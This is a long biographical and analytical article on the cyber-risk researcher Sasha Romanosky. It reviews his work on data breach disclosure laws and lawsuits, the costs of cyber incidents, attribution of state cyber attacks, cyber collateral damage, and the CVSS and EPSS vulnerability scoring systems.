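# Sasha Romanosky: Career and Research in Cyber Risk Policy

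## From corporate security to RAND and the Pentagon

Sasha Romanosky studies the economics and law of computer security. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a March report from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, lists him as a senior policy researcher at RAND. RAND is a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California, that does research meant to improve public policy. Romanosky worked in corporate security and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before joining RAND, which later lent him to the Pentagon as an adviser on cyber policy. He helped create two systems for rating software flaws and has written about data breach laws, cyber insurance and how states behave in cyberspace.

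A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, such as a factory password that nobody has changed. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability, such as a program that tries that password on every machine it can reach. A flaw is "exploited in the wild" when real attackers use it, rather than researchers in a laboratory.

Romanosky studies the economics of information security, a field that examines how incentives, more than technology alone, determine how secure systems are. A shop that stores card numbers pays the whole cost of protecting them, but its customers and their banks bear much of the loss from a theft. The shop may therefore spend too little on protection even if its engineers know what to buy.

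### Security engineering

Romanosky earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Calgary, then worked for more than ten years as a security professional in finance and e-commerce. His biography on the website of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *Sasha Romanosky*, lists Morgan Stanley and eBay among his employers. The biographies give no dates for these jobs, but according to the author's note in Romanosky (2001), *Security Design Patterns*, in 2001 he was a senior security engineer at a major financial institution in San Francisco and had over six years' experience with computer and internet technologies.

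That essay, dated November 2001, uses design patterns, an idea from programming. A design pattern is a written template for a recurring problem. It sets out the problem, the forces that make it hard, a solution, examples and the consequences, including bad ones. Joseph Yoder and Jeffrey Barcalow had already applied the format to security, and Romanosky added eight patterns to theirs. One of them, "Authoritative Source of Data", concerns programs that accept information without checking where it came from. For example, an online shop that reads a price from a hidden field in the customer's web page is open to fraud, because the customer can edit the field. The remedy is to take the price from the shop's database every time. The essay also notes a drawback, which is that new processes take longer to put in place.

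The pattern that points most clearly towards the later research is "Risk Assessment and Management". Romanosky argued there that too little protection could bankrupt a company and that too much wastes resources, so the effort should follow the risk. For the risk itself he used an equation that he credited to Peter Tippett, the executive publisher of *Information Security* magazine:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Cost

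Threat is the frequency of attempts, vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempt succeeds (not a software flaw), and cost is the total cost of a successful breach. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss. If a firm faces 50 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and a breach costs $100,000, it should expect to lose about $100,000 a year. The essay defines threat more loosely, as the frequency of "attempts or successes", but multiplying successes by the chance of success would count that chance twice. The essay also offers no data for any of the three terms. Much of Romanosky's later work can be read as an attempt to supply that data, from the probability that attackers will use a given flaw to the cost of a breach and the price of insuring against it.

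dblp's *Sasha Romanosky*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, has "Operational Security Patterns" as his first conference paper, given in 2003 at EuroPLoP, a European meeting on software patterns. Two publications followed in 2006. One was an article on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of flaws, with Peter Mell and Karen Scarfone. The other, with Cynthia Kuo and Lorrie Faith Cranor, was a study of the passwords that people build from memorable phrases. Its subject was human behaviour, and from then on he wrote less about how to build a secure system and more about what the people and firms around it actually do.

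### Carnegie Mellon, New York University and RAND

Romanosky earned his doctorate in public policy and management at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College. In his papers from those years, most of them written with the economist Alessandro Acquisti, he studied whether disclosure laws and lawsuits change what happens after a data breach. He was writing on breach law by 2008, but NetDiligence's *What's Happening in the World of Data Breach Litigation?*, an interview from November 2012, still introduces him as a doctoral candidate.

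He also held a Microsoft research fellowship at the Information Law Institute of New York University's law school. The biographies do not date the fellowship or his move to RAND, though his job titles give a rough order. The IAPP biography lists him as an associate policy researcher at RAND. In October 2017, the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy* described him as an associate at RAND on its page for Romanosky and Goldman (2017), *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage*. By 2024 he was a senior policy researcher, according to The Impact Conference's speaker biography, *Sasha Romanosky* (2024).

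### Government service

While employed at RAND, Romanosky went on secondment to the Pentagon as a cyber policy adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense for Policy, the civilian staff that advises the defence secretary. He was probably there in or around 2016. The IAPP biography that describes him as "currently detailed" to the Pentagon also lists the *Journal of Cybersecurity* among his publication venues, and his first article there came out in 2016. An essay he co-wrote in November 2016 also ends with a notice that its views are not those of the Department of Defense.

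The fullest account of the job is a biography from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that has hosted him as a speaker. According to the biography, he supervised two vulnerability programmes, described as among the department's "most critical", and advised on a range of other cyber questions. The Federalist Society says speakers usually supply such details themselves, so "most critical" is probably Romanosky's own judgement. The programmes are not named, and vulnerability programmes in a defence ministry might do very different work, such as repairing flaws in military networks or deciding when to tell a manufacturer about a flaw that the government has found.

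Romanosky later took a part-time role with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The 2024 conference biography lists him as an appointed member of its Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee. In a call for applicants, DHS described the committee's duties as "solely advisory." Its members, up to 22 in all, advised the department on how it handled personal information and served three-year terms at the pleasure of the secretary.

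The role has since ended, though some biographies still list it. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The department then abolished the privacy committee and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy.

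### Private companies that name state attackers

Romanosky has written about two problems that a Pentagon adviser would face. One is attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Governments once did most of this work when the suspect was another state. Security companies now investigate intrusions for their clients, and some publish reports naming the government they believe is responsible.

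Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, asked whether companies help or harm the United States when they publicly attribute attacks to foreign states. The article appeared two days after the White House publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a wave of attacks that locked users' files and demanded payment. Its argument starts from the different incentives of governments and companies. An intelligence agency needs very high confidence before the government accuses anyone, and officials must then consider whether an accusation would escalate a conflict or spoil a negotiation. A company gains prestige, press coverage and customers from naming a foreign state, and bears few of the consequences. It can also move faster because secrecy rules do not bind it in the same way.

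Romanosky saw advantages in this. Early publication lets other firms defend themselves sooner and allows an open debate about what states may do to one another's networks. A diplomat can also point to a company's report without making the accusation in the government's name. He also saw several dangers. A company may be wrong, or two companies may contradict each other. A report that differs from the official account or is badly timed can weaken the government's position, and a premature one can force officials to respond in public before they are ready. He discussed a proposal for an independent international consortium that would standardise the names given to attackers, publish the technical evidence and report confidence on a common scale.

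Romanosky returned to the subject in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (2021), written with his RAND colleague Benjamin Boudreaux. They warned that victims, journalists and even foreign governments may come to rely on companies for information and stop treating the US government as a useful source. They also noted that American firms avoid openly attributing operations to their own government. A tracker of state-sponsored operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, linked only 22 incidents to the United States. Romanosky and Boudreaux thought this small number could have several explanations. If the reluctance of American firms is one of them, readers who rely on company reports get a lopsided picture of who attacks whom.

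The researchers, whose work included interviews with 15 senior specialists, favoured more cooperation between companies and officials but cautioned that too formal an arrangement could backfire. Interviews on this scale are good for finding out what officials worry about, but they cannot show how often a company's accusation has upset a negotiation or made the government lose its audience, so the case for the risks still rests mostly on reasoning from incentives.

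An article from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that private attributions will lose value, which is a reason to doubt that the government will be sidelined. After the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, credible companies disputed the official finding that North Korea was responsible, and weeks of uncertainty hampered efforts to hold North Korea to account. A guilty state can learn from this and sow doubt on purpose. Meanwhile, the Justice Department now names hackers in its documents, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has begun posting samples of malicious code in a public repository. If that trend continues, the government will become a more prominent accuser. However, the article also recommends that the government share information with companies and that the industry adopt common standards for attribution, which is much of what the consortium was for. The Sony case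 is also a good example of the conflicting accounts that Romanosky warned about.

### Collateral damage without physical harm

The other line of research concerns the harm that a state's own cyber operations do to bystanders. Romanosky wrote about it with Zachary Goldman, then executive director of the Center on Law and Security at New York University's law school. Their 2016 paper, *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?*, begins with the method the US military uses before it drops a bomb. Planners identify the target and check whether protected people or objects are within range. They estimate the collateral damage, look for another weapon that would do less, and judge whether the expected damage exceeds the military advantage. The estimates are fairly reliable because a bomb has a known blast radius.

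This method counts only physical harm, but most cyberattacks cause none, since they copy, alter or delete data. If an operation accidentally wiped a civilian company's entire customer database, the existing framework would apparently not count the loss. Romanosky and Goldman thought that planners might therefore overlook serious harm, or shelve an important operation because they had no accepted way to assess it. In their longer 2017 article, the two argued that unintended effects on data alone can constitute collateral damage, and proposed ways for the military and law enforcement to estimate them.

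The main objection comes from the law of war. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. On the traditional reading, an "object" must be visible and tangible, so the loss of data does not count. The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, an influential but non-binding study by a group of experts, took this view. In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák called this view the "emerging orthodoxy" and argued against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also resisted it because it would leave medical files, tax records and bank accounts without the protection given to civilian objects.

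Governments have been slow to take a position on whether data is an object. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, but only 11 had addressed the status of data. Seven of them, including France and Germany, treat data as an object, Israel and Denmark do not, and two consider the question open. Most of the 11 therefore agree with Romanosky and Goldman, though 11 states are far too few to settle a rule of international law.

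The camps also differ less in practice than their dispute over words suggests. Biggio and Kastelic explain that states that do not consider data an object still accept that an operation against data may be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things. If an operation corrupted a hospital's records and patients received the wrong drugs, both camps would count the injuries. They disagree about losses confined to data, such as the deletion of a city's tax records. Even then, a military could include the loss in its planning estimates without conceding that the law requires it, so Romanosky and Goldman's proposal could still be adopted as policy if the legal argument for it failed.

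Romanosky and Goldman themselves raised a problem that may be harder to overcome. In 2008 the Pentagon took down an online forum used by extremists in Iraq and inadvertently caused internet outages in Saudi Arabia and Texas. To foresee such effects, planners would need to map the networks around a target in advance, and the two doubted whether most operations could justify the intelligence effort. Police forces face the same problem when they shut down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because innocent traffic may pass through the same servers. In 2016 Romanosky and Goldman knew of no public discussion of how law enforcement agencies should estimate that harm.

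### Cyberstalking

Romanosky has since applied the methods of his breach research to cyberstalking. For a 2023 paper, *Mapping the Cyberstalking Landscape*, he and Peter Schirmer developed an automated method to find every cyberstalking case brought by US federal prosecutors, then used text analysis and regression to identify which features of a case were associated with conviction and heavier punishment. A related RAND report (2023) found that prosecutors struggle to tie digital evidence to a particular offender, and recommended that Congress remove the "intent to harm" clause from the federal statute because it unintentionally protects some harmful behaviour.

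## Do disclosure laws and lawsuits make firms protect personal data?

Firms that hold personal data may spend too little on protecting it, because customers and banks bear much of the loss from a theft. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality.

In 2009 Romanosky and Alessandro Acquisti compared three remedies. Safety regulation acts before harm occurs, for example by requiring firms to encrypt files. Liability acts afterwards, by letting victims sue. Disclosure laws come in between, requiring firms to tell people about a breach while they may still have time to cancel a card or freeze their credit.

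Romanosky (2019), in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, explained that liability works best when victims know who injured them and the harm is physical. Data breaches usually meet neither condition, and a stolen identity may surface years later, when its owner cannot tell which company lost it. Regulation works better when harm is long delayed, or small and spread over many people. However, a regulator needs to know which precautions to require, and Romanosky argued that the security field had not worked out which ones prevent the most loss. He also compared a breach to a collision between a driver and a pedestrian, who should both take care. A remedy aimed only at the firm may therefore leave consumers with too little reason to choose good passwords or install updates.

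Disclosure laws do not have to specify which precautions firms should take. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, described two ways in which such laws might reduce harm. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, and firms can improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending one. Critics doubted both effects. The law professor Fred Cate argued that notices do too little if breaches hurt people and are a needless expense if they do not. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin pointed out that businesses already bore most of the cost of identity theft, about 90 percent in surveys from those years. But the bank that refunds a victim is seldom the firm that lost the data, which weakens their objection.

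### The effect on identity theft

California's data breach disclosure law, which requires organisations that lose personal data to tell the people affected, took effect in 2003. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Acquisti and Rahul Telang, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, could compare states with and without a law in the same period. They used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations across 50 states and 16 half-year periods.

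Simply comparing states' rates would mislead, because states differ in many ways and identity theft rose nationally for much of the period. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) uses two states to show how to address this. Colorado adopted a law in 2006. Between 2006 and 2007, its identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people, while those in New Mexico, which had no law, rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by 4.5, as New Mexico's did, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000, because the rate fell by 3.5 instead.

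The regression by Romanosky and colleagues extends this comparison to all 50 states. In simplified form, it is:

log(identity theft) = β × law + controls + state effect + time effect + error

The "law" term is 1 if the state has a law in that period and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, such as an unusually large number of retirees in one of them. The time effect accounts for events that affect all states at once, such as a national news story about fraud. The controls cover income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud. After these adjustments, β is roughly the percentage change in reports associated with having a law.

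Romanosky and colleagues presented the first version of the paper in 2008, using data for 2002 to 2006, and found no statistically significant effect. Only 28 states had laws by the end of 2006, and 19 of those had adopted them that year. Three more years of data added 17 adoptions and a longer record for the early states, which makes a small effect easier to tell from chance. The researchers then estimated a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The estimate in the 2011 journal version was 6.1 percent, according to Kesari.

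States with more identity theft did not pass laws sooner, so the laws do not seem to have been a response to the problem. Publicity about a new law might lead more victims to complain, which would hide part of any benefit, but the estimated reduction in identity theft held up after controlling for mentions of identity theft in local newspapers. However, the reduction was about 4 percent and only marginally significant when the analysis used reports per 100,000 people instead of logarithms, and nearly all of the effect came from the more urban states.

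The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Romanosky and colleagues described it as a 5.7 percent fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but they measured reports of identity theft from every cause. They cited estimates that breaches caused up to 30 percent of the thefts whose origin was known. If breaches caused 30 percent of all thefts, a 5.7 percent fall in the total would mean that thefts from breaches fell by about 19 percent. That would be a large drop for laws whose notices many people ignored. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, for example, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Either firms improved their security considerably or the estimate reflects something besides the laws.

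Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws saved a modest amount, about $87 million a year. They multiplied the reduction by the average number of reports a year and by $6,383, the average amount stolen per victim. Consumers lost only $422 on average, so most of the savings went to businesses. But most victims never complain to the FTC. It received about 248,000 reports in 2005, while a survey put the number of victims that year at 8.9 million. If the laws also prevented thefts that nobody would have reported, the savings were much larger.

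### Which parts of the laws matter

Aniket Kesari, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the strongest challenge to this work, partly over its method. When states adopt a policy at different times, a regression with state and time effects may compare a state that has just passed a law with one that already had one. If the law's effect in the earlier state is still changing, the estimate can be wrong.

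Kesari instead used staggered-adoption synthetic control. For a state with the law, such as Massachusetts, this method compares its identity theft rate with a weighted average of the rates in states without the law. It sets the weights so that the average closely follows Massachusetts's rate before the law, and the gap that appears afterwards is the estimated effect. The staggered version does this for many states with different starting dates, balancing a close match for each state against a close match for their average.

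Disclosure laws also vary widely between states. Some states make firms notify the attorney general as well as consumers. Others set a deadline for notice, or require notice when a thief takes encrypted data together with the key. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately, using about twenty years of FTC data.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.55% |
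| Notice to a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.32% |
| Coverage of encrypted data | −11.46% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

The estimate for the basic duty, which used a different method and covered a longer period, is almost the same as the one from 2009 data. Kesari was still sceptical of the basic duty because the average combines states where reports fell with states where they rose. Since every state now has a law, a federal statute that only copied the basic duty would probably add little.

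Romanosky and colleagues found that strict disclosure laws worked no better than lenient ones, which seems to conflict with Kesari's results. They counted a law as strict if it covered all kinds of organisation, gave individuals a right to sue and required notice whenever an outsider obtained data, whether or not harm was likely. Kesari estimates that the right to sue slightly reduces identity theft and that requiring notice of low-risk breaches increases it, so a measure that combines the two could easily show no effect. The earlier measure also left out the provisions that did best in Kesari's study, such as notice to regulators and coverage of encrypted data.

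The increase in the last row is the oddest result. One explanation is that when firms can avoid sending a notice by showing that a breach is harmless, they have a reason to build the systems needed to show this, and those systems also improve security. Another is that extra notices prompt more complaints, though Kesari saw little evidence of this.

The ranking of the provisions is less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margins of error. The synthetic states must closely match the real ones over a fairly short period before each law, and the effects of individual provisions would be hard to separate if a state added several at once. Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, who used ordinary regression on data up to 2015, agreed that notice to regulators and credit agencies helped, but found that deadlines and encryption rules made things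 worse. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found that the laws as a whole had no effect on identity theft.

Researchers who use any of these comparisons will also underestimate a law's effect if firms respond to it nationwide. A national retailer that encrypts its files to satisfy California protects customers in Ohio too, which shrinks the difference between the two states.

None of this research observes firms' security directly. Greenwood and Vaaler came closest, and found that the laws did not reduce the number of reported breaches. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided that measure because a disclosure law forces firms to report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the count can rise even as security improves. The best evidence that firms changed their practices is probably the estimated effect of the encryption provision, which is the largest in Kesari's table. California's legislators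 expected the provision to work mainly by persuading organisations to encrypt their data properly.

### Who gets sued

If notices alone put little pressure on firms, lawsuits might add some. Romanosky, Acquisti and the law professor David Hoffman studied court records from more than 230 federal data breach lawsuits filed from 2000 to 2010. They asked which breaches led to lawsuits and which lawsuits settled.

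Romanosky told NetDiligence in 2012 that only about 4 percent of reported breaches led to a lawsuit in federal court. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. For a breach with a 4 percent chance of a suit, financial harm would raise that chance to about 13 percent, and free credit monitoring would cut it to less than 1 percent. Breaches of financial information drew more suits than other kinds. Firms that had wrongly disclosed or thrown out personal data were more likely to be sued than firms that had lost a laptop or had one stolen. Cyberattacks were only slightly more likely to lead to a suit than lost or stolen hardware.

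About half of the cases settled, often for a nominal payment to the named plaintiff, though victims of actual identity theft could receive more. Defendants settled 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged financial loss, and also when the court had certified a class, which lets one case proceed on behalf of everyone affected. The result for class certification is hard to interpret, because courts often certify a class to approve a settlement the parties have already reached.

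The figures for credit monitoring are useful to a firm's lawyers but less encouraging for anyone who wants lawsuits to improve security. Firms buy monitoring after they have lost the data, so if offering it prevents lawsuits, a firm can reduce its legal risk without improving its protection beforehand. The link between monitoring and fewer lawsuits may not be causal, however. Firms that offer monitoring may also apologise sooner or have better lawyers, and Romanosky acknowledged that the study could not yet account for a firm's size and prominence or for press coverage.

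Firms can also block suits by contract. After a breach at Sony led to about 30 class actions, the company changed its user agreement to require arbitration.

Lawsuits can still be expensive for firms that win them. NetDiligence, which sells cyber risk services, found in its study of claims in 2011 that insurers paid an average of $2.4 million for a breach, much of it on legal defence and compensation. California's consumer privacy act has since increased the risk to firms. Kesari notes that it allows damages of at least $100 per record, whereas most states require plaintiffs to prove an actual loss. A breach of a million records could therefore cost $100 million even if no victim can prove a financial loss. The litigation study ends in 2010, so it cannot show how firms respond to potential damages of that size.

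### What an incident costs the firm

After moving to RAND, Romanosky studied how much cyber incidents cost firms. He analysed about 12,000 incidents from 2004 to 2015, using a database compiled by Advisen, which supplies loss data to insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the incidents included breaches of personal data, thefts of intellectual property, disruptions of service, phishing, and privacy violations such as unauthorised tracking. The typical incident cost a firm less than $200,000. This was about as much as the firm spent on computer security in a year, and 0.4 percent of its annual revenue.

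This was far below other published figures. Insurance Journal (2016) contrasted it with the Ponemon Institute's estimate of $3.5 million per breach, based on a survey of 314 companies. Part of the gap comes from the choice of average. In NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), an interview about the study, Romanosky argued for using the median, or middle value, because a few very large losses distort the mean. If nine firms lose $100,000 each and a tenth loses $100 million, the median loss is $100,000 and the mean is about $10 million.

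Romanosky concluded that firms "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on security. The security writer Bruce Schneier put it more bluntly in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), concluding that it often makes business sense to underspend and pay for the breaches. Romanosky also suggested, more tentatively, that firms might already be spending the right amount, in which case the government had no need to push them to spend more.

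The first conclusion holds fairly well for the typical firm. Romanosky compared the 0.4 percent with the 5 percent of revenue that businesses were thought to lose to fraud. The fraud figure covers a whole year, while the cyber figure covers a single incident, which most firms do not suffer every year. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed Advisen data and estimated the yearly chance of a breach at 2 percent for small and mid-sized companies. A 2 percent chance of losing 0.4 percent of revenue is an expected loss of 0.008 percent a year, so comparing annual losses makes the incentive look even weaker.

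This does not hold for every firm. The same analysis found that the smallest companies, with revenue under $100,000, would probably lose a quarter of their annual earnings in a breach. The median also doesn't show how large the worst losses can be, which a prudent manager would consider. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined the worst incidents and found a median loss of $47 million, with some losses close to 100 times the firm's annual revenue. NetDiligence raised a similar objection after its interview with Romanosky, but its example is unconvincing. It described a loss of just under $5 million as enough to cripple a small company, but it counted firms with revenue of $300 million to $2 billion as small. Even for the smallest of those, $5 million is less than 2 percent of annual revenue.

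The loss data also leaves out incidents that firms kept quiet. As the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) explains, Advisen's records come from public sources such as breach notices, company filings and lawsuits. The costs Romanosky considered were mostly bills for investigators, notices, credit monitoring and lawyers, but a fall in the share price may matter more to executives. An earlier study by Acquisti and others found only a brief drop of 0.6 percent on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) reports a longer-lasting difference, with shares trailing by an average of nearly 4.9 percent about a year after an incident became public. This is a correlation, though, and badly run companies may have both more breaches and weaker share prices. Direct costs have also grown since 2016, and Pain and Romanosky now put the median annual loss from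 a breach at nearly $3 million.

Even perfect data on firms' losses could not establish the second conclusion, because it would leave out other people's losses. In a passage of the 2016 article reproduced by the news site OODA Loop, Romanosky wrote that firms may have reached "a privately optimal level of security". A privately optimal level is best for the firm but may still harm others, just as dumping waste in a river may be the cheapest way for a factory to operate. If other people were paying for the damage, one would expect the firm's own losses to be small.

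Romanosky answered in the 2019 paper that other people do not seem to be paying much either. He cited a survey in which 13 percent of breach victims had suffered a financial loss, and government figures showing that only 12 percent of identity theft victims had any out-of-pocket expenses. In another survey, which he helped conduct, 77 percent of people who received a breach notice were very satisfied with the firm's response. He added that a firm that never had a breach would probably be spending too much on prevention, so the ideal number of breaches is not zero.

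These figures count only part of the harm. Out-of-pocket expenses exclude the money that banks refund and the time that victims spend. Kesari cites an estimate that victims need 100 to 200 hours to sort out a stolen identity. Satisfaction with a firm's apology is also a poor measure of harm, especially if the theft hasn't happened yet or the victim never connects it with the breach. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cited in their disclosure study, 56 percent of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their information.

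Romanosky argued that nobody had shown that firms spend too little on security, though he did not claim to have proved that they spend enough. He said researchers should settle this before asking how to make firms spend more. They have not yet done so, and the Atlantic Council's *Counting the Costs* (2025) found that US policymakers still lack reliable measures of how much harm cyber incidents cause. Without them, a regulator cannot tell whether a firm with a security budget of $200,000 should double it.

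## Which software flaws should be fixed first?

A firm with a fixed security budget must also decide what to spend it on, and large organisations usually have more known vulnerabilities than they can fix. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, published 25,068 new entries in 2022, each with an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hundreds of companies in which the typical firm fixed only 15.5 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

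Attackers ignore most of these flaws. From July 2016 to December 2022, sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4 percent. A firm could therefore leave most of its backlog unfixed if it knew which flaws attackers would target.

Romanosky helped build two systems for deciding which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to use a flaw.

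### Rating severity

CVSS began as a project of the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president. NIAC's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) lists Romanosky, then an eBay employee, as a member of the study group. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky (2006) pointed out in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* that before CVSS, software makers had rated flaws by their own methods, usually without explaining them. As a result, a company that ran software from several suppliers could not easily tell which "critical" flaw was worst.

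Peter Mell and Karen Scarfone worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The system they described with Romanosky has three groups of metrics:

- Base metrics describe the lasting properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and how much harm a successful attack would do.
- Temporal metrics describe things that change, such as whether exploit code or a repair is available.
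- Environmental metrics describe how much the affected system matters to a particular organisation.

The three also wrote the guide to version 2, which came out in 2007. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, reproduce its formula for the base score:

Exploitability = 20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication

Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

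Base score = (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality (secrets leaking), integrity (data changing) and availability (systems going down). If there is no harm to any of the three, the score is 0.

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet attack an online shop, with no login and no special conditions, and do partial harm of all three kinds. In version 2, the three exploitability metrics have weights of 1, 0.71 and 0.704, and each partial harm has a weight of 0.275. Exploitability is 20 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704, or about 10.0, and impact is 10.41 × (1 − 0.725³), or about 6.4. The base score is (3.87 + 4.00 − 1.5) × 1.176, which rounds to 7.5. If all three harms were complete, each would have a weight of 0.66 and the score would be 10.0.

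The weights reflect experts' judgement of what makes a flaw dangerous, and no figure in the calculation comes from data on real attacks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. Its current version, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), replaces the temporal group with a "threat" group and adds a fourth, supplemental group.

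Most users see only the base score, because it is the only part that NIST's National Vulnerability Database supplies on a large scale. Many have treated it as a measure of risk, although the CVSS specification warns against this. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) gave two examples in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*: the payment card industry required firms that handle card data to fix every flaw scoring above 4.0, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to fix those scored "high" or "critical".

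### Coverage and efficiency

Romanosky and Jay Jacobs, a data scientist then at the Cyentia Institute, used two measures to test how well such rules work. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects for repair. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them. One rule selects 400 flaws and catches 40 of the 50, so its coverage is 80 percent and its efficiency is 10 percent. Another rule selects only 80 flaws and also catches 40, so its coverage is the same but its efficiency is 50 percent. The firm gets the same protection for a fifth of the work. Picking 400 flaws at random would catch about 20.

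By these measures, CVSS is only a little better than chance. The 2019 paper tested it on 6,550 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 276. Fixing every flaw with a score of 7 or higher would have meant 2,773 repairs, with coverage of 62.7 percent and efficiency of 6.2 percent. Choosing flaws at random would have had an efficiency of about 4 percent. A cut-off of 4, close to the payment card rule, selected 95 percent of the flaws, so it did little to prioritize them.

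### Predicting attacks

Jacobs and Romanosky built the first version of EPSS with Ben Edwards, Michael Roytman and Idris Adjerid. It estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within twelve months of its disclosure. The researchers used data on 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers had exploited 921 within a year. They estimated the probabilities with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and kept only 16 inputs so that anyone could calculate a score in a spreadsheet.

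Each input has a weight. Seven concern the software maker, two the existence of exploit code, and the rest the type of flaw and the number of references in its CVE entry. The user adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The paper's example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The total starts at −6.18. It rises by 2.44 because Microsoft makes the software, 2.00 because a ready-to-use exploit exists, 1.50 because someone has published demonstration code, 2.42 for ten references, 0.57 for code execution and 0.23 for remote access. The final total is 2.98, which gives a probability of 95 percent. Without the two kinds of exploit code, the probability would be about 37 percent.

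This simple model matched the coverage of the "CVSS 7 or higher" rule with 1,091 repairs instead of 2,773. In 2020 Jacobs and Romanosky started a working group at FIRST to develop it further, and in January 2021 the group began publishing daily scores. Its members said a forecast covering a flaw's first year was of little use because they planned repairs month by month. Version 2, released in 2022, therefore predicted attacks over the next 30 days. It also replaced the spreadsheet with a central machine learning model that had over 1,000 inputs.

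Jacobs, Romanosky and Edwards worked on version 3 with Octavian Suciu and Armin Sarabi in 2023. The model has 1,477 inputs, including published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, the software maker, the age of the flaw and the individual CVSS metrics. The record of attacks contains 6.4 million observations from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Each observation is a combination of a flaw and a date, so a thousand attacks on one flaw in one day count once, although the paper's conclusion describes the observations as exploit attempts. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target does not have the flaw.

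The model is a series of decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. The researchers trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, then gave it the inputs as they stood on 1 December 2022 and compared its predictions with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. In daily use, the score can change whenever the inputs do, for example when someone posts exploit code on GitHub.

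| Rule, tested on December 2022 | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, 0.037 or higher | about 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, similar workload | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS version 3, 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
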